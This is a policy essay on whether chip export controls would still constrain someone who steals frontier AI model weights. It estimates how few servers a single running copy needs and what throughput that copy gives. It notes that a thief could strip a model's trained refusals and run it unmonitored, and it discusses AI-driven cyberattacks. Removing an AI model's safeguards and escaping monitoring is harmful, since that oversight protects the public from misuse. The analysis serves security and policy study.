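# Uses of a stolen frontier AI model that need only a few running copies

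## What a thief gets and what it takes to run it

A large AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a file of numbers called weights. During training, computers process an enormous amount of text and gradually adjust the weights until the model predicts the text well. What the model can do depends on the final values of the weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model. Companies that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability existing at the time, mostly keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

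Someone could also steal the weights. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights from thieves, including states. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses weight theft by a foreign actor as one of three scenarios for judging the US government's readiness. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance among the field's needs. Unlike a paying customer, someone who has the weights can undo the model's trained refusals and run it without the developer's monitoring.

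A thief would need chips to run the model, and the United States restricts exports of the best ones. Some analysts conclude that these controls would still limit a thief after the theft.

Nobody can yet check that conclusion against a real case, because no theft of a leading laboratory's current weights had become public by early December 2026. RAND counted one earlier leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and pointed to a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both models became public, unlike weights that a state steals and keeps secret. The closest recent parallel is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which copies behavior without taking the weights. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling American models on a large scale, according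 to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The evidence on what a thief could do therefore has to be indirect, drawn from tests, legitimate deployments, purchases of restricted chips, and misuse of models that a company hosts.

### Training is expensive and running is cheap

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. It writes a reply one token at a time, adding each token to the text so far before computing the next. Each step uses the weights without changing them.

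Training a model to produce its weights costs far more than running it, and a thief pays only to run it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a model could write the equivalent of a 100,000-word book, about 133,000 tokens, for less than 70 cents, and $78 million would pay for about 15.6 trillion tokens. These figures are from 2024, and newer models have long overtaken the ones they describe, so the gap between training and inference costs matters more than the exact sums.

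The low price per token assumes a large, busy data center. A thief cannot buy half a cent's worth of the stolen model from anyone, so the thief has to get hold of a whole machine that can run it. An idle machine costs nearly as much as a busy one. The first thing to establish is therefore how small that machine can be.

### The smallest machine that will do

An AI chip has its own fast memory next to the processor. Since the chip needs the weights for every token it computes, they should all fit in that memory, and a large model has to be spread over several chips. The unit of purchase is usually a server, one machine holding several AI chips, most often eight. The sum is simple:

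memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is a single weight. Developers can store each one in two bytes (16 bits), one byte (8 bits), or half a byte (4 bits). Rounding the weights to fewer bits shrinks the file but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example because its size is public. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the Chinese company released the weights in early November 2026 for anyone to deploy independently. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and has an 8-bit tag. If both are accurate, each parameter takes one byte and the file is 2.8 terabytes. 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT Home, gave about 5.6 terabytes for a 16-bit version and 1.4 for a 4-bit one. Both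 figures match the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter.

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has about 1.13 terabytes. AMD's MI325X has 256 gigabytes, so a server with eight has about 2.05 terabytes.

| Precision | Size of the weights | Servers with eight H200s | Servers with eight MI325Xs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5.6 TB | 5 (almost nothing to spare) | 3 |
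| 8-bit | 2.8 TB | 3 | 2 |
| 4-bit | 1.4 TB | 2 | 1 |

These are minimums. The chips must also hold intermediate results for every text in progress, which take up more memory as the texts get longer and the number of requests grows. K3.1 Pro accepts about a million tokens at a time, so anyone who wants to use that full length will want spare memory. A patient operator who is short of chips can keep part of the weights in a server's ordinary memory, but the model will then run much more slowly, too slowly for a usable service.

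K3.1 Pro activates only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time, according to 问舟, or less than 4 percent. Each token therefore takes much less computation, but the machine must still be large enough to hold the whole model, because successive tokens use different parts of it and all the parts have to be ready.

A running copy is one set of weights loaded on enough chips to answer requests. With 8-bit weights, that takes three servers. One copy can serve more than one user because it works on many requests at once, and its throughput, the number of tokens it processes per second, is far more than one person could read.

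How well this carries over to a stolen model is partly a guess, because the leading American laboratories do not publish the sizes of their models. K3.1 Pro is at least not far behind those models in ability. 问舟 reported that it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, against 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though it came only 13th in a ranking based on real users' sessions. A much larger stolen model, with 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits, would need nine H200 servers, and a model would have to exceed 40 trillion parameters before a single copy took up three dozen. All of these cases fit within a small fleet, meaning one server to a few dozen, whereas a public service runs on thousands. 问舟 rightly warned readers that being able to download a model does not mean they can run it at home. For a government, the three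 servers that K3.1 Pro needs are a modest purchase, provided someone will sell them.

### What else a thief may lack

Chips are one of three things a would-be user of a stolen model might lack. The user first needs the weights. Their size helps the defender somewhat, since terabytes are harder to move out of a network unnoticed than a short document, and RAND expected size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent.

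A thief also needs software and staff to serve the model. For K3.1 Pro this is close to trivial on paper, because Moonshot AI's page gives one command to install a free serving program and another to start it. A stolen file comes without such instructions, and the serving software has to match the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts). A laboratory's own version of that software may be secret too. RAND named the architecture and the computing power for inference as the only two prerequisites for abusing stolen weights. It judged the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take away, and a thief might infer it from the file.

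Even if a thief knows how a model is put together, running it reliably across several servers takes skilled work. A state with its own AI industry has people who do this for a living, but a criminal group may not. Export controls on chips don't restrict access to the weights or to skilled staff.

### What the US export controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, released the first of these controls on October 7, 2022, and has revised them many times since. Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to China or any other country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to send the chips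 to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries, wherever the companies operate, as the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The main exception dates from January 2026, when the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of the H200, the MI325X and weaker chips, under conditions that include a cap on volume. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. That may change, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200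 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing staff to speed up approvals.

Another rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, directly affects small fleets. Until then, a Chinese company could go to a third country to rent chips it could not import. Exporters now need a license for chips they know will go to a data center anywhere in the world that supplies "significant" computing power to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. The rule also requires a license for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies.

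For the data-center control, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the bureau's score for a chip's computing speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. Chips in the H200's class score below 21,000 each, so it takes at least 572 of them, more than 71 full servers, to exceed the threshold. The three H200 servers that can hold K3.1 Pro come to about 4 percent of the threshold.

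The threshold fits a little oddly with the reasons for the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials cite the danger that adversaries will use advanced AI to develop more effective weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and steal algorithms, and it is not obvious that any of these takes 572 chips. The threshold is still reasonable, because the bureau's summary of the rule emphasizes training, which does take many chips, and a control that covered every small rental would be very hard to enforce. A careful thief might also hesitate to put a stolen model on somebody else's computer. But this control does not cover small fleets, whereas shipping even a single server directly to a buyer in China requires a license.

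### Three ways for a control to bind

Economists call a constraint binding if loosening it would let an actor do more. Suppose an intelligence service has stolen a frontier model and has the engineers to run it. Chip controls might bind this service in three ways, and people who say the controls "still work" after a theft do not always make clear which they mean.

The controls might prevent a use altogether, because the service cannot get even the few servers that one running copy needs. They might limit the scale of a use, so that a service with three servers, for example, reads the mail of fifty people when it would like to read the mail of fifty million. Or the service might still get as many chips as it wants, but have to pay a smuggler's premium, wait some months, or use slower hardware.

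Each of these claims needs different evidence. One documented purchase of enough chips by the kind of buyer the controls target shows that the controls do not reliably prevent anything a single copy can do. A claim about scale requires comparing what a server produces with what the task consumes. A claim about cost requires knowing the prices and delays, and how much the buyer cares about them. A state pursuing a military secret may care very little.

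Whether a limit on scale matters depends on the use. Reading a whole population's mail is a bulk use, because the benefit grows with the number of people, documents or tasks covered, and so with the number of chips. Other uses may be low-volume, meaning that a small fleet of servers delivers most of the benefit. These may include intelligence work against a few chosen targets, cyber operations by an elite team, advice to weapons designers, and study of the stolen model itself. If these uses are low-volume, a thief with a few dozen servers would get most of the benefit available to a thief with ten thousand, and a limit on scale would prevent little of it.

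The question is which uses of a stolen frontier model need only a few running copies, and whether export controls would prevent those uses, meaningfully limit their scale, or only make them more expensive. The answer determines whether these low-volume uses refute the claim that chip controls continue to limit a thief, or only show where that claim stops applying.

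## The argument that chip controls still work after a theft

The United States began restricting AI chips mainly to slow the training of advanced models in China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains the controls as a policy about AI systems that take enormous computing power to create: about 25,000 chips for GPT-4 in 2023, and perhaps millions for a model in 2030. A thief skips that step. Lennart Heim, a researcher then at RAND who has written a good deal in defense of the controls, admitted as much in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from late 2024. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, Heim said, but the result is only a file, and people who get hold of it "reduce or even bypass the need for GPUs entirely". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the usual AI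 chips.)

Anyone who thinks the controls go on limiting a thief therefore has to argue from the cost of running the model. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The benefit of a model is proportional to the work it does, so half as many tokens bring half the benefit.
2. The number of chips limits how much work the model can do.
3. Export controls keep the thief short of chips.
4. Therefore the thief gets little benefit from the stolen weights, compared with an owner who has plenty of chips.

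Writers who argue this way usually spell out how short of chips China is and take the proportionality for granted.

### Who makes the argument

Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, made nearly all of this argument in *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a July 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations. He said rivals can steal weights and copy training methods, so in the long run what a country gains from AI depends mainly on "how much AI can you actually use". By ChinaTalk's count, the rest of the world has 10 to 13 times as much computing power for AI as China, and Schneider expected that ratio to last another five years.

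AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* applies the idea to theft. In its forecast scenario, China steals American algorithmic secrets and finished weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it has too little computing power. A scenario is not evidence, and this one is about which country leads the AI race, but a thief three to six months behind would still have a very good model.

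David Feith (2026) made a similar claim to the Senate Banking Committee in June, saying that frontier AI "increasingly rewards scale" in deploying systems as well as training them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, describes computing power as critical for using models in commerce and national security. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and has a commercial interest in the controls.

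There is decent evidence that a shortage of chips limits how many people a company can serve. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had to cap daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of their earlier level because demand had overwhelmed its servers. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes a commentator who thinks a small laboratory can make a frontier model with limited computing power "even if it can't afford to serve one". But a company that turns customers away can still run the model for its own staff, which may be all a thief wants to do.

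The claim that controls keep a thief short of chips is weaker. Venkat Somala argued in *Ban the H20* that officials had designed the controls to limit training, and that the controls restrict inference poorly. The speed at which a model generates tokens often depends on how fast the chip can fetch data from its memory, and memory has improved more slowly than calculating speed. A chip one generation old might therefore deliver 60 to 70 percent of a current chip's inference performance. Inference can also run on small, scattered clusters that are poorly suited to training a frontier model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the authorities' ability to contain it.

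Even so, ten to one is a large gap. We can grant, for the sake of argument, that a thief in China would have far fewer chips than the model's owner. The question is then whether a thief with few chips would get little benefit from the model.

### Ord's condition about scale

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) gives the most careful version of the argument. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, wrote it soon after OpenAI released o1, a model that gets better answers by reasoning at length before it replies. In one of Ord's scenarios, companies keep training models at roughly GPT-4's scale but use 100 times as much computing power to run them. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay, with every answer, for the longer reasoning that improves the results.

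Ord argued that inference would make up most of the thief's costs, provided the thief meant to use the model "at anything like the scale current leading models are used".

A rough calculation shows how much this condition matters. At the 2024 prices RAND gave, the $78 million OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy 15.6 trillion tokens. If a good answer takes 100,000 tokens, a hundred times as many as a plain reply of 1,000, that is enough for 156 million answers. A public service with 100 million users who each ask one question a day would use these up in less than two days. An intelligence agency that asks 1,000 questions a day would take more than 400 years. The agency would pay more per token than a busy data center does, perhaps a lot more, but hardly enough to offset such a large difference.

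Ord also described a low-volume use, in a different part of the essay and for a different purpose. Ord's rule of thumb for comparing spending on training with spending on inference is:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord suggested that someone with a small number of important tasks could multiply the inference used on them by 100,000. Those five orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, would count as 3.5 orders of magnitude in pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. The model would therefore perform as if its developer had used about 3,000 times as much computing power in pre-training. Ord warned against relying too much on such formulas, and noted that many techniques of the time stopped helping well before inference had been multiplied that far. Ord was concerned there with laws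 that single out dangerous models by their training compute, but a thief could concentrate inference in the same way.

The value of stolen weights also depends on when the laboratory spends its extra inference. In another of Ord's scenarios, it does so during training, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The model played against itself with the help of a slow search through possible moves, and DeepMind trained it to predict the results of that search without searching. After many rounds, the model could find good moves immediately that had once required a search. If language models improve in this way, the weights will contain the gains from the extra inference, and a thief will get those gains without repeating the computation. Ord expected laboratories to use extra inference in both training and deployment, so the claim that theft is losing its value can only be partly right.

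### Mass surveillance and single users

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable reasoning model, and many commentators concluded that chip controls had failed. Heim and Sihao Huang replied in an article about how AI capabilities spread in general, which did not deal with theft. They mainly argued that export controls have trouble stopping any individual training run but can hold back a whole AI ecosystem. They wrote that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their computing power for deployment, which means running models for users. A country short of chips therefore pays more for AI, can't deploy it as widely, and has less capacity to generate data that helps train the next models.

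The 60 to 80 percent figure describes companies that serve the public. It is weak evidence about an organization with a hundred users, which could run the model on a tiny fraction of the chips those companies own.

Heim and Huang thought a lack of computing power could be a significant barrier to uses that require large-scale deployment, such as mass surveillance, but they acknowledged that controls have "less impact" on single-user applications. They gave no figures, and their two examples leave out many cases in between, since one user can set thousands of agents to work and a hundred analysts can share one running copy. Heim had already said in the ChinaTalk interview that many less compute-intensive applications "still factor into national security concerns". Heim's example, AI agents, was an odd choice because, as Somala pointed out, an agent that works through many steps needs far more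 inference than a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

This admission does not damage Heim and Huang's case for the controls, which was that controls would slow a rival's AI industry and buy time, not that they would stop such uses. Heim and Huang also wanted governments to build defenses against harmful uses. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim wrote with Ashley Lin the following month, describes the controls as "cumulative constraints" rather than absolute barriers.

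The US government's most ambitious chip rule fits this reading. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, and the Trump administration later dropped it. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule would have limited most countries outside a circle of close allies to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips each through 2027. But a buyer in one of those countries could have bought up to 1,699 without a license, and they would not have counted toward the country's limit. That many chips would fill 212 servers of eight H100s, each with 0.64 terabytes of memory. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits, so one running copy needs five such servers. The exemption for small orders would therefore have covered about 42 copies.

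China got no such exemption. The rule separately set security requirements for data centers that held model weights, so its drafters evidently did not expect a cap on chips to make stolen weights harmless.

Officials have been less clear about their aims since then. The United States reopened H200 sales to China in January 2026, and Congress has grown more interested in restricting remote access to chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that together these sent "mixed signals" about what the United States wanted to accomplish. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited weapons and cyber-espionage among the reasons for its November 2026 rule on remote access, and a few servers might be enough for either.

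Anthropic's paper also treats two different kinds of harm together. One is automated repression on a scale that human enforcers could never manage, which would take a great many chips. The other arises in a scenario where a Chinese laboratory is the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. The Chinese government could then use the model to get further into American infrastructure. That risk comes simply from having the model, so a theft soon after training would create much the same danger.

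So Heim and Huang's concession does little to weaken their own position, but it seriously weakens the argument that chip controls are a reason to worry less about a theft. Joe Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only "at the right chokepoints". Whether chips are the right chokepoint for a stolen model depends on what the thief wants to do with it.

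### A cap that leaves ten servers

The argument's weak premise is that a thief's benefit is proportional to the number of tokens the stolen model generates. A million tokens of customer-service chat may be worth less to a general than one page that explains a flaw in an enemy's radar. If the benefit per token varies that much, the number of tokens is a poor measure of what a thief has gained.

Suppose a government has stolen a model and wants to run it on 1,000 servers, but export controls leave it with 10. For each use, let N be the number of servers beyond which adding more brings no further benefit. If N is at least 10 and the benefit rises evenly up to that point, the government gets 10/N of the full benefit. If N is less than 10, it gets the full benefit.

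| Use | Servers it can employ (N) | Benefit left with 10 servers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a whole population's mail | 1,000 | 1% | 99% |
| Reading the mail of one profession | 40 | 25% | 75% |
| Advising one small team | 4 | 100% | None |

The same cap all but ends the first use and leaves the last untouched.

The difference matters even more when a government wants to do several things at once, because it can choose what to give up. Suppose that reading everyone's mail and advising the small team are each worth 100 points if fully supplied with servers. With 1,000 servers, the government gives 4 to the team and 996 to the mail, and gets 199.6 points. With 10 servers, it still gives 4 to the team but has only 6 for the mail, and gets 100.6 points. It has lost 99 percent of its servers and about half of the benefit. If the team's work were worth ten times as much as the mail, the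 government would lose only about 9 percent of the benefit.

A thief short of chips will drop the least valuable work first, so the average value of a token across all uses of AI overstates what the thief loses.

All the numbers in this example are invented, and the most important is the assumption that four servers are enough. The example shows that a cap could fail to restrict a valuable use at all, but it does not show that any real use of a frontier model needs so few servers.

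### What defenders can reply

One reply, which Heim made in the ChinaTalk interview, is that national power depends on scale, so the uses a cap stops are the ones that matter. A country with a tenth of the chips might serve 1 million users instead of 10 million, and a competitor with ten times the computing power has in effect ten times as many AI "employees". Having fewer users also means less revenue and less data, which makes the next model harder to build. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but still thought the United States would keep its real advantage of having far more chips and better ones.

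This argument seems right for economic growth or a long military competition. Its defenders could put more emphasis on the fact that a stolen model goes out of date. A thief without the chips to train a successor has to steal again, from a victim who may be more careful the second time. Chip controls would then limit how long a theft stays useful, even where they do not limit what the thief can do soon after it.

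But some harms can be done quickly. In the same podcast that emphasized total computing power, Schneider said one purpose of an American lead is to find and fix software flaws before China has an equally capable model. A theft would end that lead at once. The thief's country would still have only a tenth of the computing power, but that would do little to protect an unpatched power grid.

Defenders can also reply that hard tasks may need far more inference than the toy example assumes. The cap of 10 servers starts to limit the team once it needs more than two and a half times its original 4 servers. If it needs ten times as many, the team loses 75 percent of the benefit, and if it needs a hundred times as many, it loses 97.5 percent. Increases of this size are quite possible. Ord noted that OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much computing power as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning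 model. A low-volume use for a chatbot might become a bulk use for an agent that reasons for days.

This is the better of the two replies because it applies to the uses that seem to escape the controls. Its strength depends partly on how long the thief can wait. Work that would keep 400 servers busy for a day takes 10 servers 40 days, provided the model fits on them. A weapons designer might accept that delay, but a hacker trying to exploit a flaw before the victim repairs it probably couldn't.

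The number of people sharing the chips also matters. If a public service divides 1,000 servers among a million simultaneous users, each gets a thousandth of a server. A thief who divides 10 servers among ten analysts gives each a whole server, which is 1,000 times as much. A thief can therefore have very few chips by national standards and still use more inference on each problem than an ordinary paying customer does. The thief would be at a disadvantage against an American agency that put all 1,000 servers on the same problem, and that could be decisive in a direct contest. Many uses don't involve such a contest, and for those the number of servers a thief needs depends on how many tokens the task takes, how soon the thief wants the result, and how many tokens one server can produce.

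## How much one server can produce: DeepSeek's published figures

AI companies rarely disclose how many tokens their servers process, but DeepSeek has. On March 1, 2025, it published an overview of the system that ran its V3 and R1 models, according to Huanqiu's *DeepSeek知乎披露开源周数据 理论利润率达545%*. Both models have 671 billion parameters. R1, a reasoning model, had set off the argument about chip controls that January.

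DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of ordinary service at the end of February. Each server held eight H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. An average of 226.75 servers were running, with a peak of 278. Over the day, they processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Each server averaged about 73,700 tokens per second for input or 14,800 for output.

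The word "or" matters because DeepSeek had some servers read while others wrote. The totals support this. Reading 608 billion tokens at 73,700 per second would keep 95 servers busy for a day, and writing 168 billion at 14,800 per second would keep 131 busy. Together that is about 227 servers, which matches the reported average. The figures come from the company itself, but they are at least consistent with one another.

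### Reading, writing and batching

The server first reads the request. Because the whole text already exists, the chips can process its tokens together, limited mainly by how fast they can calculate. They store intermediate results for each token in a cache, so that they don't have to process the text again for every new word of the reply. For a model built like V3, the cache takes up about 70 kilobytes per token, according to *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026). DeepSeek reported that each output token drew on a cache of nearly 5,000 tokens on average, which comes to about 350 megabytes for a typical request.

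Writing is slower, because the server produces one token at a time and its chips must fetch the weights needed for each token from memory. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters per token, or 37 gigabytes at one byte each. Fetching that much data takes far longer than doing the arithmetic, so a chip writing a single reply spends most of its time waiting for data.

Batching removes most of this waste. The server writes the next token of many requests in the same step, so it can fetch a set of weights once and use them for every request that needs them. Reading already has this advantage because a long text is in effect a batch of tokens. *Think Before You Grid-Search* put the work done per byte fetched at around 1,000 operations for reading, but only 11 for writing 64 replies at once.

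Batching can greatly increase output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three ways of running a small model with 8 billion parameters on the same 256 math problems. The model wrote 24 tokens per second when it handled one request at a time and 654 when it handled requests in batches of 32. It wrote 13,392 with a specialized serving program, which adds new requests to the batch as old ones finish. Some of that last increase came from better memory management and other features of the program, and the test did not separate their effects from those of batching.

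In DeepSeek's service, each reply appeared at 20 to 22 tokens per second, faster than most people can read. A server producing 14,800 tokens per second was therefore generating about 700 replies at once.

DeepSeek's input figure includes the 56.3 percent of input tokens that its servers had already processed in earlier requests, for which they fetched saved results from disk. Excluding those tokens, each chip read 4,026 tokens per second, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), or about 32,200 per server. Saved results can help even more when an agent repeatedly returns to the same files. *ISER-MoE* (2026) measured a reuse rate of about 95 percent in recorded sessions of coding agents.

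### From tokens to finished reports

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a server that does nothing but write produces

14,800 × 86,400 ≈ 1.28 billion tokens per day

DeepSeek also needed nearly three servers to process input for every four that generated output. Dividing the day's 168 billion output tokens among all 227 servers gives about 741 million per server. This figure is fairer for a thief, who has to obtain chips for both jobs.

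Suppose an analyst writes 1,000 to 3,000 words a day. At three quarters of a word per token, 1.28 billion tokens are about 960 million words, as much as 320,000 to 960,000 analysts would write in a day. No intelligence agency has a writing staff that large, and acquiring a server would not give it the equivalent.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the analyst's 3,000 words leave out everything the analyst thought, looked up and deleted, while the server's tokens include the model's equivalent work. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and this reasoning counts as output even if the user never reads it. An agency would also discard many attempts because the quality is uneven, and it might ask for several versions of a report to see where they differ.

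It might be more realistic to allow one million output tokens per finished report. A 3,000-word report is only about 4,000 tokens, so this leaves 249 tokens of reasoning, notes and failed drafts for each token the reader sees. A writing server could then finish about 1,280 reports a day, or 740 after allowing for its share of the reading. An analyst who writes 1,000 to 3,000 words a day needs one to three days for such a report, so 1,280 reports are a day's work for 1,280 to 3,840 analysts, which is 1/250 of the number without the allowance.

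The million tokens is an assumption, but it seems generous for research of moderate length. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model, cost $2.03 per task in its best result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The developer charges $15 per million output tokens, according to *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* by SemiAnalysis, a firm that measures AI hardware. At that price, $2.03 buys at most 135,000 output tokens, so a million would cover at least seven such searches. Agents that work on a task for days can use far more.

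At 21 tokens per second, writing a million tokens one after another takes more than 13 hours. A server finishes 1,280 reports a day by working on about 700 at once. An agency that wants a single report quickly can't use most of that capacity unless the model can divide the work into parts that run at the same time.

Somebody also has to check the reports. If each takes an hour, ten people working eight hours a day can check 80. Those 80 reports use 80 million tokens, about a ninth of what one of DeepSeek's servers produced per day on average. The number of reviewers would limit such a team's output, so more chips would not help much. This doesn't apply to tasks where a computer can check the result or where a wrong answer doesn't matter.

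### Why a lone server does worse

The published rates come from large groups of servers that split the model between them. DeepSeek used groups of four servers (32 chips) for reading and groups of 18 servers (144 chips) for writing, so the smallest complete system of this kind has 22 servers. A single H800 server could not have run the model at the precision DeepSeek used, because its eight chips have 640 gigabytes of memory and the weights take up 671 gigabytes. Two servers could hold the model but would run it much less efficiently.

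The reason is that V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers each contain 256 separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them. In a batch of 32 requests, an expert therefore receives one token on average, so the chip fetches that expert's weights to process a single token. A batch of 1,024 requests is needed to raise the average to 32 tokens per expert.

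A large group of chips can collect a batch of that size, and each chip then has fewer experts to store and fetch. Of the 256 experts, each chip held nine in DeepSeek's reading groups and only two in its writing groups, counting spare copies of some experts used to even out the load. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, likewise concluded that hosting large models of this type effectively requires several servers.

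Splitting the model also limits its speed, because the chips must exchange data in every layer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by the company's engineers, considers a case where each chip holds one expert and processes about 32 tokens at a time. Communication takes at least 241.92 microseconds in each of 61 layers, or 14.76 milliseconds per token, so each user can receive at most 67 tokens per second. With much faster links between the chips, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200.

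Other engineers soon showed that fewer servers than DeepSeek used could do as well. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 12 servers with H100 chips, which have faster links than the H800. Each server processed 52,300 input tokens per second and generated 22,300 output tokens per second. A thief with a few dozen servers could therefore run a model of this size about as efficiently as DeepSeek did, though a thief with only two could not.

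The smallest fleet that can run a model can therefore be much smaller than the smallest that runs it efficiently, as Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, before K3.1 Pro. It has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, but the published file stores most of them in 4 bits and takes up 1.56 terabytes. According to Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips is 25 gigabytes too small to hold the model, while one with eight B300s has 743 gigabytes to spare. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from an open-source project that makes serving software, gives eight of the newest chips as the minimum but advises several servers for "real production traffic". Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips, or eight servers.

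Lambda, a cloud company, tested K3 near the minimum, on two B200 servers handling 32 requests at a time, each with 8,192 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. Together the servers generated 298 tokens per second, or 149 each. Each user got nine tokens per second, a comfortable reading speed, after waiting an average of about nine seconds for the first token.

DeepSeek's service, with a similar ratio of input to output, generated about 8,600 tokens per second for each server in use, counting the servers that process input. This is 57 times Lambda's figure. Part of the difference is that K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, nearly three times as many as V3. Adjusting for that still leaves a factor of about 20, even though Lambda had newer chips. Lambda was not trying to find the maximum, and a larger batch would probably have raised the total, but the test is a fair picture of what a small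 team might get by following a published recipe.

This strengthens the argument for chip controls, because a thief with few chips also gets less output from each one. Going from 1,000 servers to two could reduce output by a factor of several thousand, rather than the 500 that simple proportion would give. Uses that need bulk output would suffer accordingly. A team of ten needs only enough output for its own work, and 298 tokens per second still comes to nearly 26 million a day, or about 26 reports at a million tokens each.

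One way small fleets can recover some of the loss is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one step. It works best with small batches, because the chips then have spare computing power. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports results from a Japanese university hospital that runs Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot AI model, on its own premises. With four requests at once, speculative decoding raised the hospital's output from 231 to 544 tokens per second. With 16 requests the gain was smaller, from 652 to 908. At 908 tokens per second, the hospital could produce 78 million tokens a day.

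Speculative decoding also speeds up K3 for a single user, from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 GB300 chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). At that speed, generating the million tokens needed for a report takes 45 minutes.

### Newer chips and Huawei's servers

Chips have improved a good deal since DeepSeek published its figures, especially in memory. vLLM (2026) noted in February that two of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a DeepSeek model at 4 bits. In vLLM's test of V3.2, a later version of V3, each chip generated 2,816 tokens per second while also processing the input. At that rate, two chips would generate 487 million tokens a day, about two thirds of what DeepSeek got from an average eight-chip server.

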